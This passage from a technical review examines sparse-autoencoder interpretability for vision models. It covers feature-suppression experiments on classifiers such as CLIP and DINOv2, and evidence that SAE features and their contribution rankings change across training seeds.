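However, Stevens and colleagues don't report how often such edits work. The only figure they give for this task, 79.9% accuracy, is for the classifier before any edit. They also don't compare these edits with edits to other features. If Clark's nutcracker already ranked second for this photograph, weakening almost any feature that supports "blue jay" might have changed the prediction in the same way. Users also choose features by how strongly they fire on the selected patches, so the examples show what some features do but don't test a contribution score.

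The researchers ran similar edits on DINOv2, with a linear classifier that gives each patch one of ADE20K's labels. Suppressing a sand feature changed the label of the sandy patches to "earth, ground" or "water", while labels elsewhere hardly changed. Suppressing a bed feature changed the bed's labels to pillows and a table. Suppressing a "car" feature also removed a van from the predicted labels, which suggests that the feature represents more than cars.

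Stevens and colleagues take the unchanged labels elsewhere as a sign that the features work independently, but sparsity could also explain them. If suppressing the feature means setting it to zero, a patch where it was already zero keeps the same token, and only attention in the remaining layer can change its label. Pushing the feature below zero would be a stricter test because it would alter every patch.

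### Reddening photographs of skin lesions

Dreyer and colleagues started from contribution scores and then edited the images. They trained a linear classifier on image vectors from WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for skin lesions, to separate melanoma from other lesions, using 3,629 melanoma images and 4,000 others. Two of the most influential features for "not melanoma" responded to a red or pink hue in the background. On average, they contributed 4.9% and 2.8% of the output.

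If these scores are right, redder images should push the classifier towards "not melanoma". The researchers doubled the red value of every pixel, up to the maximum, and tested the classifier again:

| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after reddening |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 80.5% | 59.9% |
| Not melanoma | 68.1% | 82.8% |

Both numbers moved in the predicted direction. Their average fell only from about 74% to 71%, so the intervention mainly made the classifier label more lesions harmless. In a clinic, it would miss about 20 more of every 100 melanomas.

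Doubling the red values is a crude edit, though. It sets every red value above half the maximum to the maximum, and skin is usually bright in red, so the edit probably erases detail as well as adding colour. It also reddens the lesion, whereas the attribution concerned the background. The result is good evidence that redness affects the classifier, but weaker evidence that these two features are responsible.

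Dreyer and colleagues then trained a classifier that relies less on redness. They averaged the image vectors of non-melanoma images on which one of the red-hue features was above 2.5 ($\bar{x}_+$), and of those on which it was below 1.0 ($\bar{x}_-$). The difference gives a direction for redness, and they shifted each training vector $x$ along it by a random amount:

$$u = \bar{x}_+ - \bar{x}_-, \qquad x' = x + \alpha\,(p - 0.5)\,u$$

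Here $p$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, each vector moves by up to a quarter of $u$ in either direction. The shifts make redness a less reliable clue to the diagnosis, so the classifier learns to give it less weight.

After the repair, reddening the images lowered melanoma accuracy by 5.1 ± 2.0 percentage points, compared with 20.6 ± 2.1 before. Both colour features became less important, and the one used for the repair now counted *towards* melanoma. Dreyer and colleagues consider this valid if the feature responds to the lesion itself, since some melanomas have little dark pigment and look pink or red.

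The repair tests the feature better than the first experiment did, because training altered image vectors while the test altered pixels. If the feature had nothing to do with visible redness, a direction based on it would be unlikely to protect the classifier from redder pixels. The repair may not require the SAE, since researchers could also sort the images by their average red value. The SAE was mainly useful for identifying redness as worth investigating.

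### Suppressing graffiti in a freight-car classifier

The freight-car circuit in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* includes the graffiti shortcut alongside features for containers and wheels. The paper tests whether suppressing the graffiti feature makes the classifier rely less on this shortcut.

They did the same for six other ImageNet classes with known shortcuts. For each class, they computed the circuit for one photograph that contained the shortcut, chose one layer-9 feature by hand, and ablated it. The chosen features included ones for bird feeders in the hummingbird class, eucalyptus in the koala class, water jets in the fireboat class, and tennis courts or players in the racket class.

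The main measure was again the AUC, this time comparing images of the real object with images that contain only the shortcut.

| Model | Mean AUC | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.854 | 0.849 |
| One feature ablated per class | 0.904 | 0.848 |
| SpuFix | 0.917 | 0.848 |

Ablating one feature per class reduced the share of pairs in the wrong order from 14.6% to 9.6%. SpuFix, which finds a class's shortcuts by analysing all of the class's training images, reduced it to 8.3%. The researchers treat SpuFix as an upper bound, and ablation achieved about four-fifths of its improvement. This is impressive because each ablated feature came from a single photograph but helped on other images.

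The small drop in overall accuracy could hide a much larger drop in the seven classes. A drop of 0.001 is about 50 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and the seven classes have only 350 images in total. If all the new errors were in these classes, their accuracy would have fallen by about 14 percentage points. Separate results for the seven classes would show whether the classifier still recognises freight cars without graffiti.

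The researchers also knew which shortcuts to look for. The experiment shows that a circuit can contain a known shortcut and that removing it helps, but it doesn't show how often someone would find an unknown one. It also doesn't compare the effect of removing the shortcut with that of removing other features in the circuit. If the circuit's labels are right, ablating the wheel feature should make the AUC worse, or at least improve it less than removing the shortcut does.

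### How many features can steer CLIP?

All these experiments concern features that researchers had reason to find interesting. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how many features in a dictionary can control the output at all. They set a feature to a chosen strength on every patch and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. The steerability of feature $f$ is the sum of the squared changes, averaged over images:

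$$S_f = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\sum_{w}\big(\tilde{P}_i(w) - P_i(w)\big)^2$$

$P_i(w)$ is the probability of word $w$ for image $i$ before steering, and $\tilde{P}_i(w)$ is the probability afterwards. If steering moves all the probability to one word that was previously near zero, the score is about 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over ten such words, the score is about 0.1, the researchers' threshold for a steerable feature.

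In CLIP's deeper layers, 10–15% of features were steerable. At layer 11, the researchers tested 12,000 of the SAE's 49,152 features and found that 1,322 (11%) were steerable, including about 100 that moved all the probability to one concept, such as "dragon". The others had little effect or spread the probability over many words.

A similar share of CLIP's individual neurons was steerable, but the SAE has 64 times as many features as the layer has neurons. In a sample of a quarter of each, roughly 12,000 features reached about 550 of the vocabulary's words and 192 neurons reached about 50, so each neuron reached more words on average. The SAE's advantage is that it offers many more directions to steer in, though a typical feature is no easier to steer with than a neuron.

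The 11% was measured at a steering strength of 150, beyond which the output stopped changing, so it shouldn't be read as the share of features that matter in ordinary images. For example, adding a perpendicular feature of length 1 at this strength to a token of length 10 gives a result whose cosine similarity with the feature is 0.998, so hardly anything of the original image remains. Near the end of the network, steering this strongly is much like using Logit Lens, which shows what a feature's direction represents in CLIP but not how much the feature contributes at its usual strength.

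A feature can also fail the test and still be useful. Joseph and colleagues suggest that some features may work only together with others, and that the vocabulary may lack the right word for a feature. One feature, for example, promoted "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground" rather than one specific word.

The score also doesn't measure whether the promoted words are related in meaning. A feature that splits the probability between "beach" and "sand" scores the same as one that splits it between "carrot" and "organization". The metric's developer makes this point in a LessWrong post, also called *Steering CLIP's Vision Transformer with Sparse Autoencoders*, and says the metric has many other flaws.

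### Suppressing groups of features

Joseph and colleagues also suppressed features to improve CLIP on three tasks. They chose features that fired more strongly, on average, when an unwanted property was present, so these experiments don't test contribution scores directly.

The clearest success was with written words that mislead CLIP, such as "tiger" on a photograph of something else. The researchers compared ImageNet photographs with copies that had text added, and suppressed the 495 features that responded most to the text or had similar directions. Accuracy on three test sets rose from 66% to 72%, 63% to 67%, and 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 percentage points.

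The other results were weaker. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, features for blond hair were suppressed to stop hair colour from influencing a gender classifier. Accuracy on the worst-scoring group rose from 77.78% to 81.11% in the best layers. The reported scores are all multiples of 1/180, which suggests that the group had 180 photographs and that only six more were classified correctly. The best result was also chosen from many layers and SAEs, so some of the gain could be luck. Suppressing random features made almost no difference, which suggests that the selected ones did have some effect.

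On Waterbirds, where the background misleads a classifier of land and water birds, the worst group's accuracy rose only from 22.43% to 24.61%, and in seven of the twelve layers it didn't improve. When the researchers allowed accuracy on the other groups to fall by up to 4%, the best results were much higher, at 86.67% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds.

In *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), steering CLIP's class token with SAE features improved a ViT-L/14's accuracy on all three datasets tested. This improvement doesn't establish that any one feature has the effect an attribution predicts.

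### Why a successful intervention can still mislead

Picking examples after seeing the results can make a method look much more reliable than it is. Suppose suppressing a badly labelled feature produces a sensible-looking new species 10% of the time. Someone who tries 40 photographs would then find about four good examples by chance. Stevens and colleagues may have had a far higher success rate, but we can't tell from four examples. To measure it, they could write down the expected change for every photograph in a test set and then count the successes. The expected change is easier to specify for pairs of images that differ in one known property, which the next section discusses.

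Edits can also create activations that the model never produces by itself, so the classifier's answer may partly reflect how it handles strange inputs. A strength of 150 clearly does this, but setting a feature to zero can too. A blue jay token without its blue-feather feature may still contain everything else about a blue jay, including the crest and black collar, a combination no real bird has. Smaller edits reduce this risk. Lowering the feature by 10% should change the output by about a tenth of its estimated contribution, and a researcher could check this on thousands of images.

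Other features can also make up for the one that researchers remove. Suppose a model has two features for blue, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and its score for "blue jay" is $\min(1, a_1 + a_2)$. If both have an activation of 1, removing either one leaves the score unchanged. The gradient is also zero, so neither the attribution nor the intervention shows any effect, even though removing both features would reduce the score to zero. The weak results on Waterbirds could have a similar cause, if information about the background remained in features that the researchers left alone or in the SAE's reconstruction error. Suppressing a group of features, as Joseph and colleagues did with written text, makes this less likely, but the result then applies to the group and not to any one feature in it.

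## Would another dictionary give the same explanation?

Another dictionary usually gives only partly the same explanation. When researchers train a second SAE on the same activations from a different random seed, many of its features have no close match in the first, so the list of features behind a prediction changes. In a test on vision models, removing a feature and removing its closest match from another run had nearly the same effect for 12% to 70% of features, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary.

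This matters for single images because every contribution belongs to a feature of one particular SAE. The statement "stripes contributed 0.4" makes sense only if the dictionary has one feature for stripes.

### How splitting changes a ranking

Suppose a model gives a photograph of a zebra at a waterhole a score of 1.0 for "zebra", and two SAEs reconstruct its activations equally well. Dictionary A has one feature for stripes. Dictionary B has four, for different parts of the body. The contributions are invented:

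| Rank | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stripes, +0.40 | Grass, +0.25 |
| 2 | Grass, +0.25 | Mane, +0.20 |
| 3 | Mane, +0.20 | Water, +0.15 |
| 4 | Water, +0.15 | Leg stripes, +0.10 |
| 5–7 | – | Neck, flank and rump stripes, +0.10 each |

Someone who reads only the top three features would conclude from dictionary A that the model recognises zebras by their stripes, and from dictionary B that it relies heavily on the background. Both lists are accurate, and the contributions in each add up to 1.0. Deletion tests would differ too, since removing the top three features lowers the score by 0.85 with A but only 0.60 with B.

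Researchers call this feature splitting. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, give the example of "striped belly", which an SAE might divide into a feature for stripes and a feature for bellies. (The holes in activation maps described earlier are a related problem, in which features divide up the patches of one object.)

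Splitting affects a single image only if several of the pieces fire on it. If an SAE has separate features for zebra stripes and tabby stripes, only the zebra-stripe feature fires on the zebra, and it contributes the full 0.40. Each feature's average contribution over many images still falls, because it contributes nothing on most of them.

Klotz and colleagues also describe absorption, where a general feature fails to fire on some inputs it should cover because more specialised features cover them. For example, a general stripe feature might not fire on zebras because a zebra feature already includes the stripes. The ranking for this photograph would then contain no stripe feature, even if the model depends on stripes, and adding up similar features wouldn't recover it.

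### Training the same SAE twice

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that when SAEs with 131,000 features were trained on the language model Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, only 30% of the features were shared. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs did, even at the same sparsity.

SAEs trained on vision models have the same problem. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on DINOv2 four times with different seeds. They matched the features of two runs to make each pair's directions as similar as possible, and measured stability as the average cosine similarity of the pairs. It was 0.54 for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs and 0.71 for ReLU SAEs, which reconstructed the activations less well. Fel and colleagues interpret a value near 0.5 to mean that roughly half the features reappear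 in a rerun and the other half are new. The average isn't enough to establish this, because it would also be 0.5 if every feature had a mediocre match.

In one of their examples, the second most important feature for the class "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in another run, where the most similar direction had a cosine similarity of 0.58 to it.

Similar directions don't guarantee similar explanations, though, since two features can point the same way and fire on different patches. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what the features do. Li removed a feature from every token of an image, ran the rest of the model, and recorded the change in the output, $\delta$. Removing the matching feature from another SAE gave a second change, $\delta'$. The error over 500 images is

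$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

and a pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. This is fairly lenient, because a match with the same effect at half the strength just passes. A contribution of 0.4 could therefore become 0.2 without the pair failing.

For each setting, Li trained five SAEs, sampled 128 features from each, and matched each feature to the other four SAEs. DINOv2 here is the Base-size model, and SigLIP, like CLIP, is trained on images and captions.

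| Model and layer | Features in the SAE | Active per token | Pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 58% |

Dictionary size seems to matter a lot. At DINOv2's layer 11, 70% of pairs passed with 3,072 features and 41% passed with 6,144. A larger dictionary offers finer distinctions, but those distinctions are less likely to recur in another run.

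None of the pairs passed when Li matched features to SAEs whose directions stayed random, or when Li shuffled the matches between trained features, so the recurring features are not a product of chance. The shares may be too low, because each SAE trained on only 4,000 photographs, repeated about 80 times for DINOv2 and 104 times for SigLIP. But Fel and colleagues trained on all of ImageNet and still found low stability, so more data may not solve the problem.

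These figures are for randomly chosen features, but an explanation usually lists the most important ones, which may be more stable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that reappeared across runs carried most of the signal for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable features had little effect individually. Li found something similar in vision, where the features that passed in all other SAEs usually reconstructed more of the layer's variance than random sets of the same size. The rabbit example shows that there are exceptions.

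### Archetypal SAEs

Fel and colleagues attribute the instability to the freedom of an ordinary SAE, which can place its feature directions anywhere. An archetypal SAE has to build every direction as a weighted average of real activations. Averaging over hundreds of millions of tokens is impractical, so the method first uses k-means to summarise the activations as 32,000 cluster centres, $C$. The directions are then

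$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

where each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. $\Lambda$ is a small correction that lets a direction move slightly outside the range of these averages. With the correction, the method is called RA-SAE, for "relaxed archetypal".

On DINOv2, RA-SAE had a stability of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for the TopK SAE, while explained variance was nearly the same (89.3% compared with 89.5%). Another test used collages of four objects to measure whether single features could identify which objects were present. RA-SAE's accuracy was 94%, compared with 81% for TopK.

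However, *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) shows that the stability result comes largely from how the runs were initialized. Every archetypal run used the same cluster centres, and $W$ started as the identity matrix, so the dictionaries were identical before training. The TopK runs started from different random directions. High agreement after training may only mean that the archetypal dictionaries didn't move far apart.

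To test this, Brzozowski and Chung trained archetypal SAEs on the language model Pythia-160m from different random starts. After 50 million tokens, the average cosine distance from a feature to its nearest neighbour in the other run was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. The archetypal constraint slowed convergence.

Brzozowski and Chung also criticise using cosine similarity on uncentred activations. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves vectors that point in opposite directions. In DINOv2, centring reduced the average similarity between cluster centres from 0.30 to about zero. The archetypal paper says that its activations were standardised, which would remove this problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

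A fixed starting point makes explanations reproducible, which helps laboratories compare results, but fixing the random seed of a TopK SAE would do the same. Neither method shows that the features come from the vision model rather than from the starting point. This criticism doesn't affect the collage result, which doesn't depend on agreement between runs.

### Do features match what people would name?

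Two dictionaries could use different features and still support the same explanation in words, if people could reliably tell what each feature stands for. Klotz and colleagues tested this with photographs of birds, labelled for 312 attributes such as "striped breast", and COCO scenes, labelled for 80 kinds of object. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on the class tokens of CLIP ViT-L/14 and a DINOv2 Small model.

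Because of splitting, their matching method allows several features per concept. It picks the feature that fits the concept best, sets aside the images that this feature covers, and looks for another feature that fits the rest. It stops when adding a feature no longer helps. Suppose images 1 to 4 show a striped breast:

| Feature | Fires on images | F1 | F0.5 (favours precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
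| A | 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| B | 3, 4 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A search for the single feature with the highest F1 would return C, which misses one striped bird and fires on one plain bird. The group method, using F0.5, selects A and then B, which together match the concept perfectly.

Groups of features matched the labels better than single features did for every type of SAE. When the researchers allowed up to 20 features per attribute in a TopK SAE for the bird photographs, about half the groups contained five or fewer, and very few contained more than ten. Many concepts that a person would name therefore correspond to several entries in a ranking, as in dictionary B. Even the groups did clearly worse than linear classifiers trained on the labels, so the SAEs had not isolated some of the information in the activations.

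A feature can also match a label for the wrong reason. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, and kept 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes. In one pair, a bird's plain breast becomes spotted, and in another, an umbrella disappears from a street. The features matched to whatever changed should switch on or off with it, and the researchers scored how often they did.

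For TopK SAEs on CLIP's bird images, larger dictionaries matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. The researchers recommend dictionaries of moderate size. For the scenes, how well an SAE's feature groups matched the labels was almost unrelated to how well they responded when an object was removed.

Some of the errors would mislead someone reading a single explanation. The feature matched to "sports ball" also fired strongly on a tennis scene with no visible ball, so if "sports ball" appeared at the top of a ranking, the feature might have fired on the court. Features matched to orange upperparts fired on birds that were orange underneath.

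The features were also not perfectly selective. When an edit left an attribute unchanged, the features matched to that attribute still switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes, rates that Klotz and colleagues consider low. Imperfect edits may explain some of these switches, since about a tenth of the bird pairs that passed the automatic check were faulty. The experiments cover only class-token features and record whether a feature fires, not how much it contributes to a prediction.

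### Can a description predict where a feature fires?

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested patch features from DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer. They divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid and had a captioning model describe every cell. A language model wrote a description of each feature from the captions and activations for five images that activated it strongly. It then used this description to predict the feature's activation in the cells of ten other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

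| Type of SAE | Share of features active per token | Explained variance | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 93–99% | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | 20% | 90–99% | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.28–0.43 |

Matching pursuit SAEs select features one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. The ranges cover three vision models and three sets of photographs.

The features could still be meaningful despite the low scores. Each grid cell covers 12 to 16 patches, so a caption could easily omit the small detail that a feature responds to. The ReLU SAEs are also hardly sparse, with half of their features active at once. Sixteen people attempted a similar task for two features, and their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62. That comparison used only 14 images, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.13 to 0.87.

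Chiaburu and colleagues also compared this score with six standard measures of SAE quality, including explained variance, sparsity and how much the directions overlap. Most pairs of measures were only weakly or moderately correlated. Sparser SAEs had more overlap between their directions, contrary to the theory behind SAEs. When two dictionaries explain an image differently, which one seems more trustworthy may therefore depend on the measure used.

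### Would a random dictionary do as well?

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether the usual tests can distinguish a trained dictionary from a mostly random one. They started with artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

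On the language model Gemma-2-2B, they then compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the SAE stayed random while the rest trained normally. The best of these came close to the ordinary SAEs on three tests:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Best partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions that predict when a feature fires | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
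| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The 0.87 and the 0.73 come from a version whose directions were only partly random. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, but training could still give them a similarity of up to 0.6 with some other direction. When the directions couldn't move, explained variance fell from 85% to 57% and the editing score from 0.72 to about 0.56. Ordinary SAEs were also significantly better in 20 of 30 editing comparisons across models and layers. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on SAEs.

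Their evidence on vision is much more limited. They compared the published CLIP ViT-B/32 SAEs from the Prisma toolkit with SAEs with random weights by looking at the photographs that activated rare features, and they reported no scores. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 had clearer themes, while many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

Other tests on vision models do distinguish trained SAEs from random ones. In Li's experiments, no feature passed when matched to an SAE with random directions. When Klotz and colleagues replaced a trained SAE with an untrained one, their score for edited images fell to nearly zero, but a popular "monosemanticity" score, which measures how similar a feature's top images are, hardly changed.

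Contribution scores have the same weakness, because they can be accurate for any dictionary that reconstructs the activation. Take an activation of (2, 2) and an output whose gradient is (1, 0.5). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives contributions of 2 and 1. A dictionary with a single diagonal direction gives one contribution of 3. If the output is linear, ablating any of these features lowers it by exactly that feature's contribution. Ablation can therefore show that a contribution is correct without showing that the feature is a natural unit of the model.

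### Circuits from two dictionaries

Dictionaries can also disagree about circuits, because a circuit depends on which features pass the cutoff in each layer. Li's work on attribution graphs, described earlier, tested only language models. Li also compared graphs from different training runs on Pythia-70M, writing each feature direction of one SAE as a combination of directions from another and using these combinations to translate the graph.

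The translated graph captured 85% of the original's squared edge strength using all of the second SAE's features, but 47% using only the features that SAE had selected as active. Much of the loss came from excluding features that narrowly missed the cutoff. Restoring the tenth of unselected features nearest the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, compared with 11% for a random tenth.

The two SAEs thus describe much the same connections, but a feature that appears in one graph may be just below the threshold in the other. Even two runs with the same starting weights lost nearly as much when they saw the training data in a different order. Translating a feature usually required combining several from the other SAE, since a single direction was enough in only 20% of cases.

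Vision circuits built from TopK SAEs have the same kind of cutoff, and diagrams that keep only three features per layer add a much stricter cutoff. Averaging over patches might make the circuits more stable. Computing the apple circuit described earlier with several SAEs would directly test whether the path from green to round fruit to Granny Smith appears each time.

### What can researchers do about it?

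Training several dictionaries and averaging the results works well for anything that doesn't depend on feature names. The total contribution at each patch, for example, should be nearly the same for any SAE with low reconstruction error. Features without counterparts can't be averaged, but researchers can report which ones recur. Li gives a cheap check that doesn't require running the later layers. For a feature and its match, it computes

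$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of their directions, $\rho$ that of their activations across tokens, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. A result of at most 0.25 predicts that removing either feature will have nearly the same effect, and the prediction was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs in the first test. The check is strict. With $r = 1$, $c = 0.95$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the result is 0.29, so the pair fails.

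Reporting groups of features would restore the zebra ranking, because the four stripe features add up to 0.40 again. Gerasimov and colleagues support grouping with artificial data, in which SAEs from different seeds found the same low-dimensional subspaces but divided them into different features. Other results are less encouraging. When Li replaced a feature with a fitted combination of *all* the features in the other SAE, the number of successes at DINOv2's layer 6 rose only from 304 to 345 out of 2,560. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, the best partly random SAEs were still only 3–8% behind with five features per concept instead of one.

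But Li compared one feature with a group, rather than comparing two groups. One SAE might represent plumage with features for red and yellow, and another with features for orange and brown. No single feature would have a good match, but removing both features could have the same effect in either SAE. Researchers would also need to choose the groups before seeing the contributions, or they could keep merging features until the concept they favoured ranked first.

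A more modest reply is to treat features as hypotheses. Paulo and Belrose recommend viewing an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses. In the skin-lesion experiment described earlier, an SAE feature led researchers to hypothesize that redness affected the classifier, and they then tested this by changing the pixels. That result holds even if another SAE has no such feature.

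On this view, the main problem with instability is that a single dictionary can miss features. If a shortcut shows up as a clear feature in 40% of training runs, one SAE has a 40% chance of revealing it, and at least one of three independent SAEs will reveal it 78% of the time. Extra runs help less if they all tend to miss the same features. For instance, purple underparts are so rare in the bird photographs that none of the four images that most strongly activated the matched features showed any. Changing the random seed wouldn't fix this, because the training data would still contain too few purple birds.
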